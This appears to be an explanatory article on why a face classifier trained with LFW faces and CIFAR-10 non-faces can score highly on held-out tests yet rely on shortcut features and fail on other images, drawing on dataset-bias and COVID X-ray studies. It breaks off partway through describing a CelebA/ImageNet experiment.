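# Why face detectors trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild and CIFAR-10 score well on tests, yet accept synthetic images and fail on real photographs

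## Face detectors, the two data sets and what a test score measures

Face detection is the task of deciding whether an image contains a human face and, if so, where the face is. Cameras use it to focus, and it is usually the first step in systems that identify people. Most detectors today are neural networks, which are programs with a large number of adjustable values called weights. To train one, a developer supplies labeled pictures with and without faces, and a training procedure changes the weights until the network's output agrees with the labels most of the time.

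Developers can train a face detector on two free collections of photographs. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) contains thousands of photographs of faces, and CIFAR-10 contains tens of thousands of small pictures of animals and vehicles. A network that learns to separate the two collections can score above 90 percent on images kept out of training. The same network can give a high face score to computer-made patterns that no person would call a face, and a low one to faces in ordinary snapshots. Much of the explanation is that the test score is the percentage of held-out images from these two collections that the network classifies correctly, so it doesn't measure performance on other kinds of images.

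### Detection, verification and generated faces

People use "face recognition" to mean several tasks, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Detection separates faces from everything else, regardless of whose faces they are. Verification determines whether two photographs of faces show the same person. LFW was made for verification, which *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007) calls "pair matching" and distinguishes from "merely detecting the presence of a human face".

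LFW's famous scores are therefore verification scores. *Labeled Faces in the Wild: A Survey* (Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that Google's FaceNet network reached 99.63 percent on LFW, and that people manage 99.2 percent. These scores don't measure how well a program finds faces. Verification doesn't require images without faces, and LFW has none. A program that printed "face" for any input, even a blank page, would be right about every image in LFW, so the data set can't show how often a detector raises false alarms.

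Even on face verification, the task LFW was built for, a high score does not prove that a system relied on the face. Learned-Miller and colleagues report that people who saw only the hair, body and background of each photograph still matched the pairs with 94.27 percent accuracy. Many of the pictures show celebrities whom the participants had probably seen before, which inflates the figure. The maintainers write on the *Labeled Faces in the Wild* home page that they published the data to advance research on verification, not to test commercial products thoroughly. For detection research they point to a separate collection, the Face Detection Data Set and Benchmark.

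Spotting AI-generated faces is a different task, which is to decide whether a face comes from a photograph of a real person or from an image generator. A face detector that marks a realistic generated portrait as a face is correct, because the picture does show a face. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), a study of Twitter profile images, runs a face detector first and then a classifier for generated faces. On a random sample of 1,000 Twitter images, the detector found 92.47 percent of the faces, but it also located a face in 42.53 percent of the images that had none. The researchers accepted this false-positive rate because a later stage would process those images anyway, but it would be a serious problem in a system that relied on the detector alone.

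### From pixels to an answer

A colour image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore 3,072 numbers. Most image networks are convolutional, which means that their early layers slide small filters across the grid. Each filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, so the result is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Pooling layers then shrink the grid. In the student project *Implementing Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification and Facial Recognition* (Topor, 2017), which trained separate networks on LFW and CIFAR-10, pooling kept only the largest value in every block of four. After a few rounds of filtering and pooling, the last layers combine the remaining values into one total for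 each possible answer.

Little in the early part of this process is specific to faces. *Generic Image Classification Approaches Excel on Face Recognition* (2013) tested this with a simpler system, which describes an image using a "dictionary" of small patterns. The system identified people in a standard face collection 97.5 percent of the time with a dictionary learned from 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and 97.8 percent of the time with one learned from the face collection itself. The proposed explanation is that small patches of a face and small patches of a truck contain much the same edge patterns. If so, a detector has to distinguish a face from a truck by how its later layers combine those patterns, and many different combinations would separate two particular sets of pictures.

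For a network with two possible answers, a function called softmax converts the two totals into scores that add up to one. If *d* is the total for "face" minus the total for "not a face", the face score is

p(face) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A difference of 3 gives a face score of 0.95, a difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of −3 gives 0.05. Because the two scores must add up to one, the network has no output for "neither" or for "unlike anything in training". Even a picture of television static gets a face score, which can be high.

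Training uses these scores to compute a penalty for each training image, the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. The penalty is about 0.05 when that score is 0.95, and about 3 when it is 0.05. Training then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this process many thousands of times. The calculation does not refer to eyes or noses, so a detector can learn to use any property of the pixels that lowers the penalty. Such properties include shortcut features, such as blur or a black border, which predict the label in a given data set but have nothing to do with the thing labelled.

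The program reports a face whenever its score is above a threshold that the developer picks. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed faces. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) tested single units inside a large network as face detectors, using 13,026 LFW faces and roughly 24,000 pictures of objects from ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. For each unit, the researchers tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds and reported the accuracy at the best one. Picking the threshold on the test images makes the result look a little better than it is. The mix of images also affects accuracy. A program that never reported a face would have scored 65 percent on this test, because about 65 percent of the images showed objects.

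### Finding a face in a larger photograph

The network described so far scores one small picture, but a detector also has to locate the face within a photograph. The older method is the sliding window. The program cuts a small square out of the photograph, scores it, then moves a few pixels along and scores the next one. When it has covered the photograph, it shrinks the image and repeats the scan so that larger faces fit the window. Finally, it merges overlapping hits. A single photograph can produce many thousands of windows, and any of them can cause a false alarm.

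Newer detectors start from a fixed layout of candidate boxes, called anchors, at many positions and sizes. The network classifies each box as face or background and, for the faces, computes how to move the box's edges to fit. *Advancing face detection efficiency* describes this design and criticizes its developers for concentrating on finding genuine faces and often neglecting how frequently their detectors accept things that are not faces.

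Every image in LFW passed through the Viola-Jones detector, which Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001. It was fast enough for live video on the computers of the day. The detector adds up the brightness inside one rectangle and subtracts the brightness inside the rectangle next to it. This helps it find faces because the strip across the eyes, for example, is usually darker than the cheeks below, and the bridge of the nose is brighter than the eyes on either side. A precomputed table of running sums makes each rectangle quick to measure, whatever its size. A learning procedure called AdaBoost picks, from the huge number of possible rectangles, those that best separate example faces from example non-faces. The detector applies them in stages, called a cascade, and rejects a window of the image as soon as it fails a stage, so it spends its time on the few windows that look promising.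 The detector, which programmers often call a Haar cascade, works well on upright faces seen from the front but misses many profiles.

### The two data sets

LFW holds 13,233 images of 5,749 people, of whom 1,680 appear in two or more images and the rest in only one. The images measure 250 by 250 pixels, and most are in colour. Huang and colleagues took them from a set of news photographs on the web, keeping only faces that the Viola-Jones detector had found. If an image shows several people, the face covering the central pixel is the subject and the others are background.

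CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures, 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not include people. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and an LFW photograph has about 61 times as many pixels. The standard division is 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers use the set as a general test of image classifiers and of attacks on them, as in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025).

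### The LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier

No published experiment appears to have trained a face classifier on exactly this pair, so the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier is a constructed example. It is not a far-fetched one. The makers of eblearn's *Face detection* demo, a small working program for webcams, trained it on cropped LFW images, and CIFAR-10 is an obvious place to look for pictures of other things. A developer would go about it roughly like this:

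1. Label every LFW image "face" and every CIFAR-10 picture "not a face". Nobody has to look at the pictures, since the label follows from the source.
2. Draw 13,233 CIFAR-10 pictures at random, to match the number of faces. With all 60,000 in play, a program that always answered "not a face" would be right 82 percent of the time.
3. Bring everything to one size. The CIFAR-10 pictures can stay as they are. The LFW photographs have to shrink from 250 pixels a side to 32. (One could also crop them first. Topor cut out the central 128 by 128 pixels and halved the result, which removes much of the background.)
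4. Set aside a random fifth of each class as the held-out test set. That leaves about 10,600 images of each class for training and 2,650 for testing. All photographs of any one person should go to the same side, a rule that LFW's own test procedure also follows.
5. Train the network on the larger part, set the threshold at 0.5, and count the correct answers on the test set.

Step 4 guards against memorisation. A network that Topor trained on CIFAR-100, a related data set with 100 classes, reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pictures but 47 percent on the evaluation pictures. A held-out test set exposes that kind of failure. It is much less useful for detecting shortcut features, because the test images come from the same two sources as the training images and contain the same shortcuts.

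The recipe also leaves out a step that builders of face detectors were already using in the 1990s. They ran a half-trained detector over pictures without faces and added the images it wrongly accepted to the training set as non-faces. The recipe instead takes its non-faces from CIFAR-10 without selecting the ones the detector gets wrong.

### What the scores measure

*Facial classification Using Hybrid Quantum Machine Learning* (Bandlapalli, Katakam and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published study to the example. It used 25,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 25,000 non-faces from CIFAR-10, and kept a fifth of the total for testing. A Haar cascade first finds and crops the face. The system then reduces each picture to eight numbers and feeds them to a simulated quantum circuit with only 72 adjustable parameters. On the 10,000 test images, half of them faces,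 it correctly classified 95 percent of the faces and 97 percent of the non-faces, which works out to 4,750 faces found and 250 missed, with 4,850 non-faces rejected and 150 accepted. The standard measures are calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all images with the right answer | 9,600 of 10,000, or 96% |
| Precision | share of the images called faces that are faces | 4,750 of 4,900, or 97% |
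| Recall | share of the faces that the system called faces | 4,750 of 5,000, or 95% |
| False positive rate | share of the non-faces that the system called faces | 150 of 5,000, or 3% |

Bandlapalli and colleagues give the accuracy as 97 percent and the precision as 96, which does not quite fit their other figures, but a difference of one percentage point does not matter here. Their method used only eight numbers per picture, so telling CelebA from CIFAR-10 evidently does not take a detailed description of a face. The task was still not trivial for every method, since a conventional network that the team trained for comparison, apparently on only 1,000 images, reached 85.1 percent.

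The detector in the Twitter study, *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, had a recall of about 92 percent, close to the 95 percent here, but its false positive rate was 42.53 percent, compared with 3 percent here. The two systems differ in too many ways for this to be a controlled comparison. But a false positive rate depends on which non-faces are in the test set, and a random sample of what people post on Twitter differs greatly from ten classes of animals and vehicles.

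Bandlapalli and colleagues found that spectacles made hardly any difference to accuracy (96.8 percent with them, 97.5 without), and that accuracy was still 94 to 97 percent for faces turned by up to 30 degrees. It fell to 60 percent past 45 degrees, and to between 60 and 70 percent under direct light. Some of the loss on side views came from the Haar cascade, which missed many of the profiles before the circuit could classify them. A difference between the kinds of images a network was trained on and those it is used on is called distribution shift. A held-out score estimates how often the network will be right on more images from the same sources. It applies to other images only as far as they resemble those sources, and it doesn't measure how close that resemblance is.

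Some images differ from the training data by design. A synthetic fooling image is made by a computer search that keeps altering a picture, often starting from random noise, until a detector scores it as a face although people see none. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an existing image that changes the network's answer. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a blog post on research in this area, describes the change as often imperceptible and says that a person still classifies the picture correctly. The attacker does not always need to know the network's weights. One attack covered in the post required only submitting images and reading the answers, and it worked against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. A random fifth of LFW and CIFAR-10 contains no images of either kind, so a network's errors on such images cannot lower its held-out score.

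## What inspection of the two data sets shows

Anyone can inspect LFW and CIFAR-10 before training a network on them, and their creators published most of the details of how they built them. From those details, one can work out which kinds of faces and non-faces are rare or missing in the training data, and list the differences between the two data sets that have nothing to do with faces.

### How LFW came together

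The photographs come from Faces in the Wild, a collection that Tamara Berg and her colleagues at Berkeley gathered from news articles on the web. Berg's group matched names to faces automatically, by analysing the pictures together with their captions, and got 77 percent of the names right. Other researchers wanted to use the pictures, but the collection had too many wrong names and duplicates to serve as a test. Huang and colleagues therefore went back to the raw photographs and did the following:

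1. They ran the Viola-Jones detector over every photograph. They used the copy in OpenCV, a free library of vision software, with the settings file for frontal faces.
2. A person looked at each detection and threw out those that were not faces.
3. They dropped any face they could not name from the caption or from general knowledge.
4. They removed duplicates, meaning pictures that came from the same original photograph, even if someone had since cropped or recompressed it. Nearly identical shots by two photographers standing side by side could stay.
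5. They enlarged the detector's box 2.2 times in width and height. Where the larger box ran past the edge of the photograph, they filled the gap with black pixels.
6. They resized the result to 250 by 250 pixels and saved it as a JPEG file.

The false detections from step 2 would have been useful non-face examples for training a detector, because a detector had already mistaken them for faces. Huang and colleagues left them out of LFW because a verification data set didn't need them.

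Step 5 gives nearly every image the same layout. The detector's original box takes up 1/2.2 of the final picture's width (about 114 of 250 pixels) and about a fifth of its area. The rest is hair, neck, clothing and background. When the LFW/CIFAR-10 recipe shrinks the picture to 32 pixels a side, the box is between 14 and 15 pixels across and sits in the middle. Huang and colleagues describe the face as "usually (but not always) centered" and usually at a similar scale.

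The black filling appears whenever a face was close to the edge of the news photograph. In an invented example, the detector's box is 100 pixels wide and its top edge is 20 pixels below the top of the photograph. The enlarged box is 220 pixels wide and reaches 60 pixels further up, so it starts 40 pixels above the photograph. The top 18 percent of the LFW image is then pure black, or about 45 of its 250 rows, which becomes about 6 of 32 rows after shrinking. Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with one of their first matched pairs but do not say how many images have it.

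Resizing also left some LFW images with less detail than others, although they all have the same number of pixels. If the enlarged box around a small face in a crowd was 110 pixels wide, the software had to stretch it to more than twice its width, which blurred it. Large portraits were shrunk instead and kept their detail.

### Faces that the 2001 detector missed

No later step could recover a face that the Viola-Jones detector missed in step 1. On the LFW home page, Huang and colleagues call detection by Viola-Jones the "only constraint" on the faces, but it is a considerable one. Their 2007 report acknowledged that the filter left LFW with a limited number of side views and few views from above or below. Other data sets can have the same problem. *Vision-based Human Gender Recognition* (2012), a survey, warns that researchers who crop faces with a detector can end up with mostly frontal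 and near-frontal ones.

LFW contains only faces that Viola-Jones detected, so it cannot show how many faces that detector misses. If someone ran the same version with the same settings on the original news photographs, it would find every LFW face, whether it detects 95 percent of all the faces in those photographs or 50 percent. Huang and colleagues do not report how many faces it missed, but someone could still estimate this by going through the original photographs. The raw images still exist, according to *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposes a standard questionnaire for documenting data sets and fills one in for LFW as an example.

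The same datasheet raises the possibility that the detector makes systematic errors by race, gender or age. If so, the mix of people in LFW depends on both who gets into the news and whose faces the detector finds. Counting the people in the data set can't separate these two effects.

### Who is in LFW and who is not

In 2007 Huang and colleagues stressed that LFW had a broader mix of races, settings and expressions than the laboratory collections of the time, some of which showed a few dozen people in one or two rooms. They later warned on its home page that LFW has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, and that many ethnic groups hardly appear or are absent. They also warned that few of the images have poor lighting, extreme pose, strong occlusion (something covering much of the face) or low resolution, and that LFW is too small to support strong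 statistical conclusions about subgroups.

In 2014, Hu Han and Anil Jain of Michigan State University had three crowd workers label each image by apparent age, gender and race. Theirs is the most detailed published count, and *Datasheets for Datasets* reproduces their percentages. The last column below applies those percentages to the roughly 2,650 faces in the held-out test set of the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier.

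| Group | Share of LFW | Expected among 2,650 test faces |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 77.5% | 2,054 |
| Female | 22.5% | 596 |
| White | 83.5% | 2,213 |
| Black | 8.47% | 224 |
| Asian | 8.03% | 213 |
| Aged 0 to 20 | 1.57% | 42 |
| Aged 21 to 40 | 31.63% | 838 |
| Aged 41 to 60 | 45.58% | 1,208 |
| Over 60 | 21.2% | 562 |

The decimal places make these figures look more precise than they are. Crowd workers assigned the categories based on how people looked. The three racial groups add up to 100 percent, so the table has no category for anyone who fits none of them. The datasheet also describes the percentages as shares of the images in one place and shares of the people in another, which matters because some politicians appear in LFW many times and most people only once. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, also describes LFW as mostly white, male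 and under 60, but it cites the same count, so it is not independent confirmation.

Even with that uncertainty, a high test score can hide complete failure on the smallest group, faces aged 20 or under. A network that missed all of these faces and got everything else right would miss about 42 faces in a test set of 5,300 images, and its accuracy would still be 99.2 percent.

LFW also contains some plain mistakes, but they matter much less. Its home page lists about two dozen, nearly all wrong or inconsistent names, such as a picture of Abdullah Gul filed under Recep Tayyip Erdogan. The label is still correct for face detection, since the picture shows a face. Three of the errors are duplicates filed under another person's name, so a developer who splits the data by name could still put the same picture in both the training and test sets. Three pictures out of 13,233 would not noticeably affect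 the score.

### How CIFAR-10 came together

CIFAR-10 is a small, cleaned-up part of 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University assembled from the web. According to *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009), they searched several image search engines for every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a large dictionary database, and kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each noun. They shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels and removed those that were mostly white, because these tended to be drawn figures rather than photographs.

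The search term gave each picture a very unreliable label, so Krizhevsky and his colleagues paid students to go through the results for ten classes and reject whatever did not belong. A student assigned to ships looked at the results for "ship" and for narrower terms such as "cargo ship" and "frigate". Krizhevsky told the students to keep a picture only if someone asked what it showed would be likely to name the class. They were to reject line drawings, cartoons and pictures in which two objects were about equally prominent, but unusual viewpoints and cluttered backgrounds were welcome. The students were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and Krizhevsky's team checked every label afterwards.

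For its original purpose this was careful work. It has side effects when someone uses the result as a collection of non-faces. The students' instructions did not tell them to avoid people. A picture with a person as prominent as the horse should have failed the test of one main object, but a small rider, or an owner crouching behind a dog, could get through. The LFW/CIFAR-10 recipe labels all such pictures "not a face". At 32 pixels a side the faces in them would be only a few pixels wide, and Krizhevsky gives no count of them. (CIFAR-100, the sister data set, would be a much worse choice, since it has classes for babies, boys, girls, men and women.)

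CIFAR-10's omissions are probably more important. Six of its ten classes are animals, which is useful because a network has to tell a cat's face from a person's. But it has no class for hands, statues, clothes, furniture, buildings or printed text. The rules about drawings and white pictures also removed most images that are not photographs. Together the two data sets contain practically no abstract patterns, cartoons, blank walls or television static. Training penalizes a network for giving a high face score to a truck, but hardly ever for giving one to a pattern of stripes, because such patterns are so rare in the data.

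In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, had racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels and contained some offensive pictures. Its creators withdrew it and asked other researchers to delete their copies. CIFAR-10 is still available, with a note on the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page that image collections from the web may contain sensitive material. Krizhevsky's list on the CIFAR home page gives the position of each CIFAR-10 picture in 80 Million Tiny Images, but researchers who deleted their copies can no longer look up the corresponding entries.

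### Duplicates and label errors in CIFAR-10

A test picture that closely matches a training picture makes a test easier, because the network can classify it from memory. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for such pictures in CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the training set and used its internal description of each image to find the training picture most similar to each test picture. One person then inspected the pairs, from most to least similar, and stopped after 20 in a row showed different things. Of the 10,000 test pictures, 286 had a duplicate in the training set and another 39 had one within the test set, 3.25 percent in all. None of the duplicates were exact copies. Most came from the same camera shot with different cropping or colours, and the frog and automobile classes had the most. Barz and Denzler note that Recht and colleagues had put the figure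 at 8 percent, so the total evidently depends on the search method and on what counts as a duplicate.

To measure the effect, Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images and retested six kinds of network. The average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points. ResNet-110, one of the six, had made no mistakes on the test pictures with duplicates in the training set, and its overall error rate rose from 5.26 to 5.77 percent.

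The effect on the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier should be smaller still. The recipe uses only 13,233 of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, so the training set contains fewer possible matches. If duplicates are spread evenly, about 16 of the 2,650 non-faces in the test set would have a counterpart among the training images, or about 45 using Recht and colleagues' figure. Even if the network got all 45 right purely from memory, and would otherwise have got them all wrong, duplicates would raise its accuracy by less than one percentage point, so they can't explain why it scores above 90 percent.

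Label errors are rarer. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten well-known test sets. They trained a network, had it predict labels for pictures it had not been trained on, and flagged the pictures where the prediction disagreed most strongly with the given label. They flagged 275 pictures in CIFAR-10. Five crowd workers looked at each one, and the label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. By this test, 54 of the 10,000 pictures had wrong labels, or 0.54 percent, against an average of at least 3.3 percent across the ten test sets. The true number could be higher, because nobody checked the unflagged pictures.

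Most of these errors are harmless in a test of face detection, because a cat labelled "dog" is still a non-face. A picture with a visible human face would matter, but the study wasn't designed to find those. The crowd workers had to say whether they saw the given label, the network's suggestion, both or neither, so they would have accepted a picture of a horse with a rider as a horse.

### Differences between the sources that do not depend on a face

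The way each data set was built left traces in its pictures. These traces correlate with the labels because every face comes from Labeled Faces in the Wild and every non-face comes from CIFAR-10.

| Property | LFW | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | News photographs of people with known names | Search results for ten kinds of object |
| Stored size | 250 by 250 pixels | 32 by 32 pixels |
| Resizing | To 250 pixels, then again to 32 for the classifier | Straight to 32 pixels, from web images |
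| Position of the subject | Near the centre, at nearly constant size | Often near the centre, but size and viewpoint vary |
| Black borders | Present when the face was near the edge of the photograph | Not part of the procedure |
| File format | JPEG | Raw pixel values |
| Colour | Mostly colour, a few greyscale | Stored in colour |

How much of this reaches the network depends on how the developer brings the pictures to one size. Shrinking LFW to 32 pixels, as in the recipe, removes some of it. For example, JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and can leave faint edges between them. Shrinking from 250 to 32 pixels turns each block into roughly one pixel, so most of that pattern should disappear. (The CIFAR-10 pictures probably went through JPEG too, since most photographs on the web are stored that way.) The black borders and the constant size of the face survive. Sharpness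 is harder to predict, because some programs average all the pixels that go into a smaller one, which gives a smoother result, and others pick only a few, which gives a more jagged one. The LFW pictures have also been resized one more time than the CIFAR-10 pictures, quite possibly with different software.

A developer who instead enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 250 pixels would create a much bigger difference. Each enlarged picture would have 187,500 numbers but only the information in the original 3,072, and it would look badly blurred next to an LFW photograph. A program that measured only sharpness could then probably sort most of the images correctly.

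Centring is a weaker clue than it might seem, because both data sets have something in the middle of the image. Krizhevsky found that the pixels of the tiny images tend to be symmetric from left to right and from top to bottom, which he attributed to people holding the camera level and pointing it at the main object. Only LFW images nearly always show the central object at the same size, with a margin of similar width around it.

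Colour could be a stronger clue. The middle of an LFW picture is usually skin-coloured, while many CIFAR-10 pictures of ships, airplanes and frogs are likely to contain a lot of blue or green. A network that checked for skin colour in the middle and little else might do well on the held-out test set, but it would also mistake the palm of a hand for a face.

Inspection can't settle whether a network relies on the traces in the table. Eyes, noses and mouths also predict the label very reliably, so a network could reach the same score using the face, the traces or both. People inspecting the pictures also check only the properties they think of, whereas training can pick up a regularity in the pixel values that nobody would notice by eye. To find out what a network uses, one has to break the link between a trace and the label, for instance by adding black borders to the CIFAR-10 pictures, and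 see whether the face scores change. Researchers have done such experiments with other data sets.

The effects of LFW's gaps have to be tested on newer collections of photographs. LFW has no babies, for example, so it can't be used to test whether a network that has never seen a baby would recognise one. The network might, because babies have eyes and mouths in the usual places, but it might not.

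## Experiments in which the source of an image gives away its label

All the classifier's faces come from LFW and all its non-faces come from CIFAR-10, so a network that recognises the collection could score as high on the held-out test set as one that recognises faces. The two networks' outputs would differ only on images from outside these collections.

| Images | Answer of a network that recognises faces | Answer of a network that recognises the collection |
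|---|---|---|
| Faces from LFW | Face | Face |
| Animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 | Not a face | Not a face |
| Pieces of news photographs without a face, prepared like LFW | Not a face | Face |
| Faces in tiny web pictures, prepared like CIFAR-10 | Face | Not a face |

The training and test images all belong in the top two rows, where the answers agree.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as those of real use. Labelling an image by recognising which collection it came from would be a shortcut, and the properties used to recognise the collection, such as LFW's black borders, would be shortcut features. They argue that many known failures of neural networks are symptoms of shortcut learning, and that it may affect all learning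 systems, including animals and people. How likely a network is to label images by their collection depends partly on how easily it can tell collections apart, which several groups have measured.

### Networks that name the data set

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which collection an image came from, a task they called Name That Dataset. They used a support vector machine, which is simpler than a neural network, and trained it on 1,000 images from each of twelve collections, including 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10's images. On new images, the best version was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

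This was partly unsurprising, because some collections contain more city streets and others more landscapes. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cut out of the photographs in five collections. The classifier still named the right collection 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The cars also differed between collections, with more side views in one and many racing cars in another.

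Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, 2024) repeated the game with three of them: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC and DataComp (both gathered from the wider web). They trained a modern network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 new ones from each. It identified the correct collection 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. A network with only 7,000 adjustable values reached 72.4 percent. Twenty machine learning researchers, who had unlimited time to browse the labelled training images, averaged 45.4 percent. People who compare LFW with CIFAR-10 by eye are therefore likely to miss differences that a network can use.

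Two of Liu and He's other tests bear on the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier. In one, they reduced all the images to 32 by 32 pixels, the size in the recipe, and accuracy fell only to 68.4 percent, so resizing doesn't hide where images come from. In the other, they drew three random samples from YFCC alone and treated them as separate data sets. A network could memorise which training image belonged to which sample, but on new images it did no better than guessing. The high scores on different collections therefore reflect differences between them.

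### Content or traces of processing

Researchers still disagree about what those differences are. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the images in the same three collections and trained a new network on what was left each time.

| What the network received | Right collection named |
|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0% |
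| The image after compression and reconstruction by another network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| A map of the types of object, without their texture | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| The image's pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

They concluded that the collections differ mainly in what the images show and how the objects are shaped. Low-level traces such as JPEG compression seemed to matter less, because the reconstruction in the second row should have removed many of them, yet it lowered the score by less than five points.

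Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, pointing out that the original images in the three collections have different typical sizes. Software resizes them all to one size before training, and stretching a small image leaves different marks in the pixels from shrinking a large one. To test whether networks use these marks, they generated textures that showed nothing and gave them to three networks trained to identify which collection an image came from. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.

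Saleknia and Sabokrou's other evidence is harder to interpret. When they shrank every image to 112 pixels and enlarged it to 224, accuracy dropped from 84–87 percent to 68–72 percent, but shrinking also destroys real detail. Liu and He reduced their images further, to 64 pixels, and lost only about six points, though they had a hundred times as many training images. Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained networks on only the difference between each image and a shrunken and re-enlarged copy, and got 88 to 89 percent, but these difference images still contain the edges of objects, which are part of the content.

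Both groups are probably right in part. A network named the correct collection from captions nearly twice as often as it would have by guessing, and resizing marks can't explain this because captions contain no pixels. The blank textures have no content, so marks alone can also be enough to identify the collection. How much content and marks each contribute to the 84.7 percent is still unknown.

Traces of how an image was taken or processed can also interfere with recognising what it shows. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier could often tell from those numbers how strongly an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized, and with some encoders it was right more than 80 percent of the time. The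 researchers also photographed the same scenes with smartphones and older digital cameras, then used the encoders to match each photograph to the one from the other type of camera. One encoder that was almost perfect at this fell below 85 percent when all the wrong photographs came from the same type of camera as the photograph being matched.

A follow-up experiment deliberately tied the traces to the labels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned one of 22 fairly high-quality JPEG settings to each of 1,000 ImageNet object classes. During training, each image got its class's setting with a certain probability, and otherwise a random one. As that probability rose, the network became more accurate on test images with the same link between class and compression, and less accurate on the original test images. Weak links did no noticeable harm. Tying the amount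 of resizing to the class instead produced the same pattern.

This compression experiment is the best evidence that a network will use an invisible trace even when the object is clearly visible. The LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier is in one respect a more extreme case, because it has only two sources and two labels, so a trace of the source is enough to determine the label. In the compression experiment, 1,000 classes shared 22 settings, so the setting could only narrow down the class and the network still had to use the object's appearance.

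### Chest X-rays from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) that these teams had taken their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and the rest from another. They built a data set the same way, with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital.

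DeGrave and colleagues' network did well on held-out images from these two sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the network's complexity did not cause it. Journal figures might also show more obvious cases than ordinary hospital X-rays do, but the drop remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

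They then mapped the pixels that most influenced the network. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources. Moving a letter from a COVID-19 image onto a negative one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that two less visible properties of COVID-19 X-rays, contrast and sharpness, can also act as shortcuts.

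DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, a set of positive and negative images from one region, published by one research team. These networks, too, did well on their own held-out images and badly elsewhere, so choosing similar sources was not enough to fix the problem. Testing on outside images can miss a shortcut if those images share it. For example, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays in both data sets, so a network could use positioning and still do well on the outside test.

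The comparison with X-rays applies only partly to faces. Signs of COVID-19 in an X-ray can be faint or absent, whereas the face in an LFW image is large, central and easy to see, so a network can learn to detect it without relying as much on a shortcut.

### A face classifier with one source per label

The closest face experiment in the literature on bias has the same design as the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (2019), Amini, Soleimany and colleagues trained a network on 200,000 faces from CelebA and 200,000 pictures from non-human categories of ImageNet, all at 64 by 64 pixels. They tested it on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, balanced by gender and skin tone. They cut each portrait into overlapping windows of several sizes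 and counted a success if the network accepted any window as a face.

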